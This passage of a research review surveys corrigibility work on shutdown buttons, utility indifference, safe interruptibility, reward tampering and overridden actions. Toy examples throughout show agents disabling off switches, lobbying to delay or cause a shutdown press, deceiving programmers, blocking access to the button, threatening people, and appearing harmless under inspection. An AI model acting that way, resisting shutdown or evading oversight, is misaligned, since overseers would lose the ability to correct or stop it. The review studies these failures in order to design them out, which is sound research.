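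The choice also involves a trade-off, because a TI-considering agent protects its reward function from accidents, while a TI-ignoring agent lets users change it. Designers may not always make this choice deliberately, because the learning algorithm can determine it. Eric Langlois and Everitt studied that connection with modified-action MDPs, in which something can override the agent's actions.

An agent can also falsify the input to its reward function without changing the function itself. In another version of the grid, where the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to its camera, a standard agent covers the lens with them and walks to the goal area. Bill Hibbard proposed basing rewards on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on the camera image. An agent that knows it has taped up a picture does not believe there is a diamond. For the proposal to work, the reward function has to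 interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and the agent must have no reason to change how it represents them. A TI-ignoring design meets the second condition but not the first.

Everitt and colleagues say that their designs leave open how to specify a good reward function. They also consider only agents that do maximise the objective in the diagram, which may be the paper's most important restriction where shutdown is concerned. A trained system might have learned to pursue something else, and a diagram of its training objective would then not describe its incentives correctly.

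### Objectives that leave out some effects

In several of these remedies, the agent plans as though it could not affect some part of the world. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turned this approach into a general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write down a reward for it and deliberate influence on it could easily do harm. A user's political beliefs are an example. Designers would struggle to say which beliefs the system should promote, so it is better for the system to have no incentive to promote any.

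Let Z be the delicate part, let a be an action the agent is considering, and let ā be a default action. The agent scores a by the utility it would bring if Z developed as it would have after ā. The score therefore includes the effects of a on everything except Z. This is a path-specific objective, meaning that it counts only the effects that travel along chosen paths in the diagram. None of those paths leads from the action through Z to utility, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

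In the simplest test of path-specific objectives, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1 and the short way gives 10, but a person is standing in the short way. The agent can push the person into a river without losing any reward. A standard agent does so and collects 10. An agent with a path-specific objective plans as though the person will stay on the path, so it takes the long way and collects 1. In a variation, this second agent chooses a random action 10% of the time. If it pushes the person into the river by accident, it then takes the short way. It will not move the person in order to get more reward, but it does respond to changes that have already happened.

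If the delicate part is an off switch, an agent with such an objective would gain nothing by disabling the switch on purpose. But, as in the ice-cream test, it would carry on with its task if the switch broke by accident, and it would have no reason to avoid breaking it as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues call the condition that rules out such accidents stability, meaning that the delicate part is unlikely to come to harm when nobody is trying to influence it. They consider stability hard to prove and note that earlier proposals, including several remedies for reward tampering, had implicitly relied on it.

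Their second experiment tests a case without stability, using a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users in the simulation grow more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. Preferences still drifted, because an accurate recommender shows users more of what they already like, which increases their interest in it. Preferences drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random.

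The method is also hard to apply. The user must decide which parts of the world are delicate, draw a correct causal graph and estimate how the delicate part would have developed after the default action. Beyond a single time step, experiments cannot measure this development without further assumptions, although a simulator can calculate it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest cruder substitutes, such as assuming that the delicate part stays as it is now. In the recommender experiment, these did almost as well as simulating a default policy.

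### Several decisions and unknown structure

Most of the proofs concern agents that make a single decision. *Incentives from a causal perspective* describes two ways of applying them to agents that decide repeatedly. The analyst can treat the agent's whole policy as one decision, but can then no longer tell which choice an incentive belongs to. This is a serious loss for shutdown, because tampering with the button and obeying it become parts of the same decision. The analyst can also study one decision and assume that the policies behind all the others are fixed, but this fails when those policies would adapt. For example, an opponent who knows that the agent has gained some information may play more cautiously, which can leave the agent worse off than it would be without the information.

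An analysis that ignores adaptation can miss an incentive. In a common type of learning system, an actor chooses actions that a critic will score highly, while the critic learns to predict the real reward. If the analyst holds the critic fixed, the actor has no instrumental control incentive on the state of the world, because its objective is only the critic's score. Yet the actor behaves as though it were trying to control the world, because the critic keeps adjusting its scores to match the reward.

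The group has since found a complete test for value of information for a single agent with several decisions, provided the agent remembers enough of what it knew and did earlier. The review lists general tests for the other incentives as future work. *Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, addresses the related problem of where the diagram comes from. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. In principle, researchers can then find the decisions and utilities in a system by changing how one variable responds to another and seeing which other mechanisms adapt. The same idea implies that the single-decision tests can be used only if no other mechanism adapts to the change under study.

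*Agent Incentives* acknowledges that the causal structure must be known, but argues that this is less of a problem for AI systems than elsewhere, because designers choose what a system observes and what it is trained to maximise. The lack of any measure of an incentive's strength has been harder to fix. In the tampering example, the agent disabled its button when the penalty for doing so was 1 and left it alone when the penalty was 4, but the diagram was the same in both cases. The later review still describes the analysis as binary, and leaves it to future work on "causal mechanism design" to determine when an agent will respond appropriately.

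Diagrams are also poor at showing structure that changes as events unfold. For such cases, the 2019 paper recommends decision trees and game trees, which are more flexible but take up much more space. Shutdown is one of these cases, because the agent has no further decisions to make after the button is successfully pressed. A causal influence diagram still has to include the later decisions, and the fact that they have no effect must be specified outside the diagram.

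## Making indifference to the button work, 2017 to 2021

In the tampering example, the agent disabled its button because a press cut its utility from 10 to 0. If it received 10 in compensation after every press, disabling the button would only reduce its utility by 1. Utility indifference means adjusting an agent's rewards in this way, so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing a button press.

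Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A capable AI would simply take control of the detonator first. To remove its reason for doing so, Armstrong adjusted its utility u in every future in which some event X sets off the explosives:

v = u − U(X) + U(not X)

U(X) is the average utility of the futures that share a given past and include X, and U(not X) is the average for futures with the same past but without X. After the adjustment, both groups have the same average, so the agent is indifferent to how likely X is. The designers can make this adjustment without understanding u, which is useful because they would not want explosives if they understood it.

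*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) adapted the idea to agents whose utility function changes while they run. *Indifference and compensatory rewards* (Armstrong, 2017) stated the general rule, which is to give the agent a reward equal to the utility it expects without the change minus the utility it expects with it.

### Where the 2015 designs failed

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, tried to turn indifference into a full design for a shutdown button. They set five requirements:

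1. The agent shuts down after a press.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause one.
4. It builds sub-agents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

In the model, the agent acts, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. The simplest design uses a normal utility function if the button is not pressed. If it is pressed, the design uses a second function that assigns a fixed utility c to shutting down.

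For example, suppose the agent's ordinary first action is worth 10 without a press and c with one, and the probability of a press is 0.5. By deceiving the programmers, the agent can lower that probability to 0.1, but this reduces the value without a press to 9. The ordinary action is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c and the deception 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c, so the agent does better by deceiving if c is below 7.75. If the agent can instead raise the probability of a press to 0.9, with the same reduction to 9, it does better by raising it if c is above 10.25.

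Soares and colleagues proved that such thresholds always exist. If c is too low, the agent will use resources to avoid a press, which breaks requirement 2. If c is too high, it will use resources to cause one, which breaks requirement 3, and it might deliberately do harm to get somebody to press the button. In the example, setting c to 10 avoids both problems, but the designer would have to know in advance how much the agent could achieve without a press. Carey's later attempts to reward a robot for accepting shutdown had similar problems.

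Their next design therefore used Armstrong's method, in which the agent calculates the compensation itself. After a first action a and a press, it receives an extra

E[normal utility | no press, a] − E[shutdown utility | press, a]

This design fails requirement 4, because an agent that expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed has no reason to preserve its shutdown behaviour or pass it on to a successor.

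It can also fail requirement 3. Suppose the agent can make a bet and build a small arm that presses the button if the agent loses. An ordinary step of work is worth 20. The bet yields 40 with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise, which averages 12, so the agent should decline it. But if the button isn't pressed, the agent must have won, so the first term of the formula values the bet at 40. If the agent loses, the arm presses the button and the agent receives compensation as though it had won. Holtman simulated this case in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020). An agent with the 2015 formula took the bet at every probability of winning he tried, from 0.3 to 0.7.

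Koen Holtman, who had worked in safety engineering, later concluded that Soares and colleagues had used a conditional probability where they needed a causal counterfactual in Judea Pearl's sense. Conditioning on "no press" treats the absence of a press as evidence that the agent won the bet. Intervening to remove the button's influence leaves the odds at 0.3, which makes the bet worth 12. Holtman had at first partly blamed the 2015 model's assumption that nothing in the world can alter the agent's utility function, but he later thought this mattered much less.

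The conditional probability also leaves the formula undefined when the agent is certain that the button will be pressed, because the agent must then average over futures with a total probability of zero. Armstrong warned in 2010 that his own formula could divide zero by zero in this way, and suggested tying the explosives to a quantum measurement, whose result the agent could not foresee. With a button, the problem remains because the agent may be able to foresee a human's decision to press it.

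### Events that an agent can rig

The bet is attractive because the agent can link the button to an outcome that suits it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call an event unriggable if its expected probability, after any history, is the same whatever policy the agent follows, and riggable otherwise. An agent can still learn about an unriggable event, but it cannot make the event more or less likely.

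In their example, a robot at a concert gives wristbands to adults at the door and later serves drinks at the bar. Half the attendees are old enough to drink, and each person looks the right age with probability 2/3. The robot may give a wristband, refuse one, or check the person's ID, in which case it loses a point. Humans then check 1% of attendees, correct any wrong decision and deduct a point from the robot for it. At the bar, the robot gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses a point for serving someone without one.

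If the robot judges people by their looks, its expected reward is about 0.5 per attendee. If it gives everyone a wristband, its expected reward is 0.99, because it then sells a drink to almost everyone and pays a fine only once per 200 attendees. The robot therefore rigs the event that its bar reward depends on.

One remedy, the policy counterfactual, replaces the riggable event X with a hypothetical event Y, which is that X would have happened if the agent had always followed a fixed default policy π₀. After a history h, the probability of Y is

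P(Y | h) = Σ P(s | h) · P(X | s, π₀)

where the sum runs over the possible starting states s of the world. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that Y is unriggable. The second factor involves only the default policy, so nothing the agent does can change it. The first factor is the agent's belief about how the world began. Its actions can make this belief more accurate, but they cannot shift it in a chosen direction, because a correct reasoner's future beliefs equal its present ones on average.

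If the default policy is to check every ID, Y means the attendee is old enough. Serving someone who looks too young is then worth about 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, with or without a wristband, so the robot gains nothing by giving that person a wristband.

This works for wristbands but not for off switches, because a real press would not control an agent whose reward depended on whether people would have pressed the button under some default policy. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge this and offer another method, the causal counterfactual. It requires two unriggable events, one to stand in for a press and one for its absence. Each must never be more probable than the event it stands for would be if the agent did all it could to prevent that event. Once a press is certain whatever the agent does, the stand-in for "no press" has probability zero, and the agent pursues only the reward that applies after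 a press. In the concert example, one stand-in is a human checking the attendee and finding a valid ID, and the other is a human checking and finding none. The robot cannot choose whom the humans check. Designers of a shutdown button would have to find suitable events for their own case.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also show that an agent will act as though an unriggable event could never happen if it receives the same fixed reward whenever the event occurs. For example, an agent whose reward is constant if a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, just as an agent certain of tails would.

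The method closest to a stop button is a change of goals at a known time, from a reward R to a reward R′. Just after the change the agent receives the corrective reward

C = V*(R) − V(R′)

where V*(R) is the most it could still have expected under the old reward and V(R′) is what it does expect under the new one. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the agent then acts optimally for R until the change and optimally for R′ afterwards. They also point out a weakness, which is that an agent that deleted the corrective reward would neither gain nor lose by doing so. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the whole of V(R′), so that the agent has a small stake in keeping the arrangement. This is the problem with requirement 4 again, and it was the main one that Holtman set out to solve.

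### The car factory

In a paper first released in 2019, Holtman puts an agent in charge of a car factory for 25 time steps. At each step it can build ten petrol cars or ten electric cars. A petrol car is worth 2 to the agent until people press a "stop petrol car production" button and −2 afterwards, while an electric car is always worth 1. If the agent doesn't lobby, people press the button after step 6. It can also build nine petrol cars and use the remaining resources for lobbying, which moves the press earlier or later. The agent's lobbying power is the number of steps by which one lobbying action moves the press.

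The agent predicts everything perfectly and always acts optimally, so the simulation shows what its rewards encourage without errors of learning. With a lobbying power of 0.5, the agent has to lobby twice to delay the press by one step. It gives up two petrol cars, worth 4 in total, but earns 20 instead of 10 on one step, so it gains 6 before discounting. In the simulation, it lobbied at nearly every step before the press. With a power of 1.5 or more, it lobbied often enough that people never pressed the button.

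Changing the value of an electric car after the press changes this behaviour. Holtman tried seven values from 0.5 to 3.5. Up to 1.5 the agent lobbied for a later press, and from 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier one. Only at 2.0 did it stop lobbying. At that value, a step is worth 20 both before and after the press, so the timing makes no difference and lobbying only wastes a car. (Because lobbying has a cost, values very close to 2.0 would presumably work too.)

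A designer could not rely on finding this value. The factory has to run with it from the start, and if people chose it only when they pressed the button, the agent would have a reason to lobby over the choice. Holtman credits Armstrong with the insight that the agent can calculate the balance itself at the moment of the press. In Holtman's version, it then receives a single payment of

f = V(normal goal) − V(post-press goal)

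Each V is the most an agent with that goal alone could earn from the current state onwards. The calculation does not condition on whether a press occurs or return to an earlier step.

Suppose there is no discounting and the button is pressed after step 6. The agent has earned 120. It could have earned 19 × 20 = 380 more from petrol cars, but will earn 19 × 10 = 190 from electric ones. The payment covers the difference of 190, which brings the lifetime total to 500. If the button is pressed after step 10, the agent has earned 200, will earn 150 from electric cars and receives a payment of 150, so the total is again 500. Lobbying would only reduce the total, and the simulated agent did not lobby at any level of lobbying power.

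The starting point of the calculation matters. Holtman also tested a version that dropped the conditions from the 2015 formula but still started one step back. This version counted the cars built just before the press twice. Nine petrol cars were worth 18 under the old goal and −18 under the new one, so the agent received a bonus of 36. Since later rewards counted for less, an agent with strong lobbying power brought the press forward to collect the bonus sooner.

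### What the proofs cover

Holtman proves that the agent acts exactly like one with only the normal goal before the press, and exactly like one with only the post-press goal after it. The proof works backwards from the press. The compensating reward is the same whatever the agent does next, so it cannot affect any later choice. It also cancels the value of the post-press goal and replaces it with the value of the normal goal. A state in which someone has just pressed the button therefore has exactly the value it would have for an agent with no button, so the agent cannot improve any earlier choice by taking the press into account.

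These proofs cover only some of the requirements. Holtman also adds a sixth, that the agent must maintain the sensors and actuators it will need after a button press.

| Requirement | What supports it in Holtman's design |
|---|---|
| 1. Obey the press | Proof, under stated conditions |
| 2 and 3. Neither prevent nor cause a press | Argument, if interfering with the button costs the agent something and the normal goal gives no separate reason to interfere |
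| 4. Only stoppable successors and sub-agents | Proof that the agent has an incentive to keep its own post-press goal; an assumption about some sub-agents |
| 5. Pursue the normal goal until a press | Proof, under the same conditions |
| 6. Maintain what shutdown will need | An added penalty, tested in simulation |

A small change in output can determine whether the agent meets requirements 2 and 3. The agent left the button alone when pressing or disabling it reduced output during that step by 1%, was indifferent when output stayed the same, and pressed or disabled the button when doing so raised output by 1%. Designers therefore have to ensure that interfering with the button reduces output. Holtman suggests that an operations centre send regular encrypted messages permitting the agent to continue. People would press the button by stopping the messages, and the agent would have to break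 the encryption or steal the key to disable it.

On requirement 4, Holtman goes beyond the 2015 paper by making the reward function part of the world, where the agent or something else can alter it. The reward adjustment at the press subtracts what an agent with the proper post-press goal would receive. If the agent changes that goal beforehand, it will receive less reward after the press by the original standard, but the amount subtracted will stay the same. The agent therefore has an incentive to protect the goal that makes it obey, as long as a press is possible.

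Sub-agents are harder to handle, because an agent with the payment alone is indifferent between building a second assembly line with a stop function and building one without it at equal cost. Holtman's penalty for requirement 6 makes the agent choose the line with the stop function, since a line that kept producing petrol cars after the press would lower its score under the post-press goal. But that goal counts whole cars, so the penalty has no effect on a line that makes only petrol engines. For such cases, Holtman assumes that a capable agent will usually want to be able to stop and redirect its sub-agents. That seems plausible for an agent that expects its plans to change, but this agent plans as though the button will never be pressed.

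The sixth requirement is needed for the same reason. In one simulation, the electric car line breaks permanently at step 10 unless the agent repairs it at step 3, which means building one fewer car. An agent with only the payment skips the repair and can build nothing useful once the line breaks. Holtman adds a large penalty that applies whenever an agent with the post-press goal could no longer achieve a small minimum utility. The penalty applies equally in the hypothetical future that the agent uses to calculate its payment, so it gives the agent no reason to change when the button is pressed.

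### Hostile universes and self-sabotage

The proofs require that the agent's best action always leaves its reward function intact. Holtman uses two invented animals to show how this requirement can fail. The first is an unstoppable weasel that enters the computer and chews the wiring. No design could obey its button if such a weasel existed. The second is a cat that offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes the payment formula. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, and then began to lobby. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to its reward function, it refused until the cat offered 5,006 cars.

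With a penalty that large, the agent might devote substantial resources to protecting its reward function from unlikely events such as meteorite strikes, and blackmailers could extract payments by threatening to alter the function. Holtman therefore claims only that the design works in a large set of "non-hostile" universes, and leaves open how it would fail under a successful attack.

The first version of the proof also requires that nothing outside the agent's computer responds to which reward function is inside it. Holtman could not complete the proof without this condition, so he looked for an agent that could exploit its absence. The agent he found builds a device that stops electric car production if it detects an agent with only the post-press goal. The device never operates, because the real agent's reward function also contains the normal goal and the payment formula. But the payment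 calculation uses a hypothetical agent that has only the post-press goal. In that calculation, the device stops the hypothetical agent's production, which lowers the deduction and raises the payment. The real agent then lobbies for an early press.

An online article that shares Armstrong's title, *Utility indifference*, reports that Yudkowsky and Fallenstein had found a flaw in an earlier compensation formula, which also subtracted a utility. The article gives the rule "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function." Holtman kept the negative sign but changed the hypothetical. In the improved formula, the imagined agent's computer holds the same reward function as the real agent's, but the imagined agent acts as though it had the other goal, so the device has nothing to detect. This version requires only that the agent preserve its reward function.

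### An agent that meets the requirements and still lobbies

A button can switch the agent only to a goal that its designers wrote in advance. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) replaced the button with an input terminal through which authorised people can upload a new reward function at any time, including one that makes the agent stop. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that matches or exceeds people at general problem solving.) After each upload, a balancing term compensates for the change by adding the value of the old function minus the value of the new one.

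Holtman proves that this agent always chooses the action it would choose if its current reward function were never going to change. Holtman also shows that if the signal from the terminal affects the world only through the agent's actions, the agent is indifferent to who or what controls future signals.

The first result has a side effect that Holtman calls "bureaucratic blindness". In one simulation, the agent stops production at step 6 to install machinery for building more petrol cars, although it can predict that people will end petrol car production immediately afterwards. It never uses the machinery. Holtman compares it to a government agency that keeps granting subsidies under an old policy until the day the new one takes effect. This waste is a drawback of keeping the agent out of the decision about policy.

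The blindness can also lead the agent to lobby. In Holtman's second toy world, if people upload a new reward function and the agent keeps building petrol cars, the people conclude after three steps that the system is faulty and attack the factory to disable its petrol car equipment. The attack would never actually happen, because the real agent would obey the upload. But the agent plans as though it will build petrol cars forever, and in that imagined future the upload leads to the attack. Delaying the upload delays the attack, so by the agent's calculation it can gain from lobbying for a delay.

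The agent lobbied when its lobbying power was between 0.4 and 0.8, but not at 0.3 or below, or at 1.0 or above. A very powerful agent could postpone the imagined attack until late in the run, and had less reason to interfere with the upload. Holtman finds this encouraging because the safeguard works better for the more powerful agents in this example. However, the example is a single toy world, and it shows that an agent can satisfy all six requirements and still try to influence the people who correct it. Holtman accepts this limitation because he sees no way to build a sensor that reliably detects manipulation, whereas engineers know how to supply the signals the terminal needs.

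### Planning in an edited world

The balancing payment is hard to interpret because the agent has to imagine other agents to calculate it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) obtains exactly the same behaviour from the terminal agent without any payment. The design uses two causal diagrams. The "learning world" describes how the agent acts and collects observations. The agent uses these observations to build a model, the "planning world", which the designers deliberately make different from reality. The agent finds the best action in the planning world and performs it in the real one.

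Pressing the stop button stops the real agent, but in the edited planning world a press has no effect on the agent's ability to act. The agent therefore finds no direct benefit in preventing a press. Holtman uses the same method to add two automatic stops. One triggers after a fixed time, and the other triggers if the agent expects to achieve more than a set limit, which could indicate a sudden growth in its power.

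Suppose the agent can either make ten paperclips or use the terminal to upload a reward function that returns 10^10000 at every step. If it plans for the upload's effect on future rewards, it will choose the upload, and even a 1% chance of winning would make it worthwhile to fight the people guarding the terminal. Holtman's edit redirects the arrows in the planning diagram so that all future rewards depend on the function installed now. Uploading then earns nothing in the current step and doesn't change later rewards, so the agent makes paperclips. In the terms of causal influence diagrams, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on the future signal, because no path leads from its decision through that signal to its utility. The "TI-ignoring" agents of Everitt and colleagues, which plan as though their reward function will not change, work in much the same way.

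The agent may still have other reasons to interfere with the stop button. It is indifferent to the signal, but not to the metal in the terminal, which it could turn into paperclips. Holtman suggests placing the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent scrap metal nearby that is easier to get. The problem is more serious if the agent considers threatening people unless they help it make paperclips. The people in its planning world still believe that the stop button works, so they are more likely to give in if the agent first blocks their way to it. Carrying out this plan in the real world would block people's access to a working button.

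The agent could also damage the button through random exploratory actions or errors in its learned model. Holtman argues that no single mechanism can reduce these risks to zero, and recommends several independent ones, as in other kinds of safety engineering. He still lists stopping every sub-agent in an emergency as an unsolved problem.

### A hand or a falling rock

All these designs assume that the agent's model contains something that corresponds to a button press. In an online discussion of Holtman's work, Alex Turner, who was then working on theorems about power-seeking, argued that nobody knows how to identify such things reliably in the model of a very capable agent. For example, AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, considers every computable environment. If it had a channel that read 0 or 1 at each step, it would have no obvious way to tell the worlds in which humans press the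 button from those in which a rock falls on it. Turner expected systems built with existing machine learning methods to have far messier models than AIXI.

Holtman replied that his agent does not have to tell whether a person or a rock pressed the button, because any press stops it. He did not trust a learned classifier to distinguish the two in every emergency, and preferred to accept that a rock might occasionally stop the agent for no reason. He added that engineers routinely make systems respond to simple binary signals, even when a learned model is otherwise a black box, by testing the system under the conditions in which it will work and then keeping it within them. Turner answered that people might not survive such tests on a system with general intelligence, and asked how anyone could keep the world from changing. Holtman proposed controlling a smaller environment. For a paperclip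 factory, this would mean using physical barriers, human supervision and automatic stops to keep the agent inside, and keeping disruptive people and radically new technology out. He advised against building an AI that could rebuild its whole way of reasoning.

Holtman's reply seems adequate for the button press, which can reach the agent as a single digital signal, but it is less convincing for what should happen afterwards. To penalise sub-agents that ignore the button, a reward function has to identify the processes the agent created and define what stopping means for each. Holtman's example is a hobby club that the agent founded and subsidises, where people build petrol engines for fun. After a press the agent would probably end the subsidy, but it is unclear whether it should also disband the club, or stop the members from starting another with their own money.

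## Learning agents that are interrupted or overridden, 2016 to 2021

Holtman's agents plan with a model of the world, but many systems have no such model and learn by trial and error while people supervise them. A supervisor who keeps stepping in changes the experience an agent learns from, so the agent can learn to avoid its supervisor even if its reward function is correct.

### A warehouse robot in the rain

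*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry in a box for a reward of 1. It rains half the time. If the robot is outside in the rain, a human shuts it down and carries it in, and it gets no reward. The average reward for going outside is therefore 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its designers consider carrying boxes the more important job.

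If the robot treats the shutdown as something that happens in the world, the shutdown becomes part of the task. Orseau and Armstrong instead treat it as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, as though the robot had decided to stop. Let I(h) be the probability that an interruption is called for after the history h, let π_int be the policy that the agent must follow during an interruption, and let θ be the probability that the agent complies. An agent with its own policy π then takes action a with probability

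θ·I(h)·π_int(a | h) + (1 − θ·I(h))·π(a | h)

A learning agent is safely interruptible if interruptions during learning do not change the policy it finally learns. Formally, for any rule I for when to interrupt and any policy π_int imposed during interruptions, there must be some schedule for raising θ, the probability that an interruption takes effect, towards 1 such that the agent's own policy still becomes optimal for a world without interruptions. The agent's policy is compared with the optimal one from the situations the agent has actually reached, including those it reached because of interruptions. The strong version requires the shortfall from the optimal value to tend to zero, while the weak version requires this only of the shortfall's average over time.

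### Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. After each step, the agent moves the entry some way towards a new estimate. If the step brought a reward r and led to a state s′, Q-learning uses the rule

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)]

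and Sarsa uses the rule

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·Q(s′, a′)]

Here α is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor. Q-learning takes the maximum over every action available in s′, while Sarsa (short for state, action, reward, state, action) uses the action a′ that the agent actually takes there. Q-learning is therefore "off-policy", meaning that it can learn the value of the best policy while following another. Sarsa is "on-policy", meaning that it learns the value of the policy it follows.

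Both rules can be applied to the warehouse by treating each job as a separate episode without discounting. Outside, the robot can carry a box for a reward of 1 or stop for a reward of 0, and an interruption forces it to stop. Both algorithms learn these two values correctly, but they differ on the value of going outside. Q-learning always uses the larger of the two values, so its estimate is 1 and the robot goes out. Sarsa uses 1 on dry days and 0 on wet days, so its estimate settles around 0.5 and the robot stays in to sort boxes for a reward of 0.6.

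Now suppose the robot can jam its off switch before it leaves, which reduces its reward by 0.1. Both algorithms assign a value of 0.9 to a trip with a jammed switch. Q-learning assigns 1 to a trip without jamming, so its robot leaves the switch alone, while Sarsa assigns 0.5, so its robot jams the switch.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense and that Sarsa is not safely interruptible even in the weak sense. They repair Sarsa with "Safe Sarsa", which draws a′, the next action used in the learning update, from the agent's own policy when an interruption has dictated the real action. The proofs require a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other and tries every action in every state infinitely often.

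Constant interruptions could prevent this exploration, so θ has to start below 1. On one schedule that satisfies the theorem, the agent disregards a press with probability 1/log t at step t. This is a serious drawback in a button meant for emergencies, because the agent would disregard about one press in seven at step 1,000 and still about one in fourteen at step 1,000,000.

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether algorithms that search directly for a good policy, without a table of values, could easily be made safe. They also thought that scheduled interruptions, such as an hour's shutdown at 2 a.m. every night, might need a completely different solution, because the agent ought to prepare for them.

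### When several agents learn together

Their definition compares an agent with the optimal policy for its environment. With several learners, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, and most algorithms are not guaranteed to reach an optimal joint policy. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) shows that interruptions can also affect agents that nobody interrupts.

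In the paper's example, Adam's self-driving car is in front of Bob's on a narrow road. Both cars earn reward for speed and lose reward for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he does not dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to drive too close. Adam's car still obeys him fully, but he can no longer brake safely when there is snow on the road. Giving each car its own safely interruptible algorithm would not solve this, because Bob's car learns from what happens to Adam's.

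El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define safety by what agents learn from each step. A group of learners has dynamic safe interruptibility if it meets two conditions for any pattern of interruptions:

- On some schedule with θ rising to 1, the agents still try every combination of actions in every state infinitely often.
- Given the agents' current Q-values, the state and the action, the probabilities of the next Q-values do not depend on θ.

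Whether a group meets the second condition depends on what its members can see. "Joint-action learners" observe everyone's actions and keep a value for each combination of actions. They meet the definition if they explore enough and use a "neutral" update rule. A rule is neutral if, once the actions are known, θ affects neither the calculation nor the recorded reward and next state. Q-learning is neutral, unlike ordinary Sarsa. The drawback is the size of the table each agent must keep, which has over a million entries per state for ten agents with four actions each.

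"Independent learners" keep values only for their own actions, and Q-learning is not enough to make them safely interruptible. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove this with a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and receive a reward of 1 if their choices match. Suppose the second agent plays 0 in 90% of rounds. The first agent's average reward for playing 0 is then 0.9. If interruptions force the second agent to play 1 in 90% of rounds, that average falls to 0.09. The first agent cannot tell why its reward has fallen, so it learns that 0 is a bad choice. A joint-action learner would still record that the reward is 1 when both agents play 0.

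The remedy is for agents to learn nothing from any step in which one of them was interrupted. After every step, all agents receive a signal that shows whether this happened. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that independent learners then meet the definition if they also use a neutral rule and explore enough.

Discarding interrupted steps works only if an interruption depends on the state and the agents' choices, not on the step's outcome. Suppose a manoeuvre puts a car in a ditch half the time, and every step that ends there is logged as interrupted. With those steps discarded, the car would learn to treat the manoeuvre as harmless. Orseau and Armstrong had already warned that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce bias.

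Even under the right conditions, interruptions still affect how often the agents visit each state. If the agents could settle into several patterns of behaviour, interruptions can push them towards one. The proofs assume lookup tables and a fully observable environment. El Mhamdi and colleagues expected neural networks to overfit to the states that interruptions push the agents into, and suggested choosing training examples to counteract this. They also noted that the slow schedules for θ guard against an operator who tries to interrupt every agent at every step, so practical systems could use faster ones.

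### The off-switch gridworld

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) turned the problem into a small test that later researchers have often reused. An agent crosses a grid to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. Its path includes a tile where, with probability 0.5, an interruption holds it until the episode ends after 100 steps. The agent can instead detour to a button that disables the interruption. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which uses the same grid, lists the direct route as 8 steps and the detour as 12.

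The direct route therefore earns 42 without an interruption and −100 with one, for an average of −29. The detour always earns 38, so an agent that maximises reward presses the button. To measure safety, Leike and colleagues score the agent on a hidden performance function that counts only the episodes without an interruption. The direct route scores higher on this measure, by 42 to 38. They call the measure an imperfect approximation because it can fail if the agent knows in advance whether an interruption is coming.

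The researchers trained two neural-network agents for a million steps each. A2C, which learns on-policy, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, an off-policy descendant of Q-learning, did not. Rainbow behaved this way only after they changed its code so that it learned from the action the interruption imposed ("up") rather than the one the agent had proposed ("left").

In the warehouse example, if the log records "carry" on wet days, when the robot in fact stopped, the value of carrying falls to 0.5. A Q-learning robot would then also stay inside or jam its switch.

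A second grid tests the opposite problem. On its way to a pot of gold, the agent can drink whisky, which earns it a reward of 5 but makes 90% of its later moves random. Rainbow drank the whisky because it estimated the value of drinking as if it could still follow its best policy afterwards. When Leike and colleagues gave Rainbow a Sarsa update, it learned to walk around the whisky. They attributed both results to the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning.

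### A model of overridden actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, tested that explanation with a more general model. A modified-action Markov decision process (MAMDP) adds to an ordinary MDP a function P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. The agent chooses the "virtual" policy, and the "empirical" policy describes the actions that are actually executed. In an ordinary MDP the two policies are the same.

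Because P_A can depend on the whole policy, the model covers more than off switches. For example, a supervisor might inspect the agent's neural network before letting it act, or a damaged motor might make some movements unreliable. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways an agent might avoid overrides that reduce its reward. It can change the state of the world, such as by disabling a switch or hiding from its supervisor, or it can change its policy so that the override does not trigger, such as by looking harmless under inspection.

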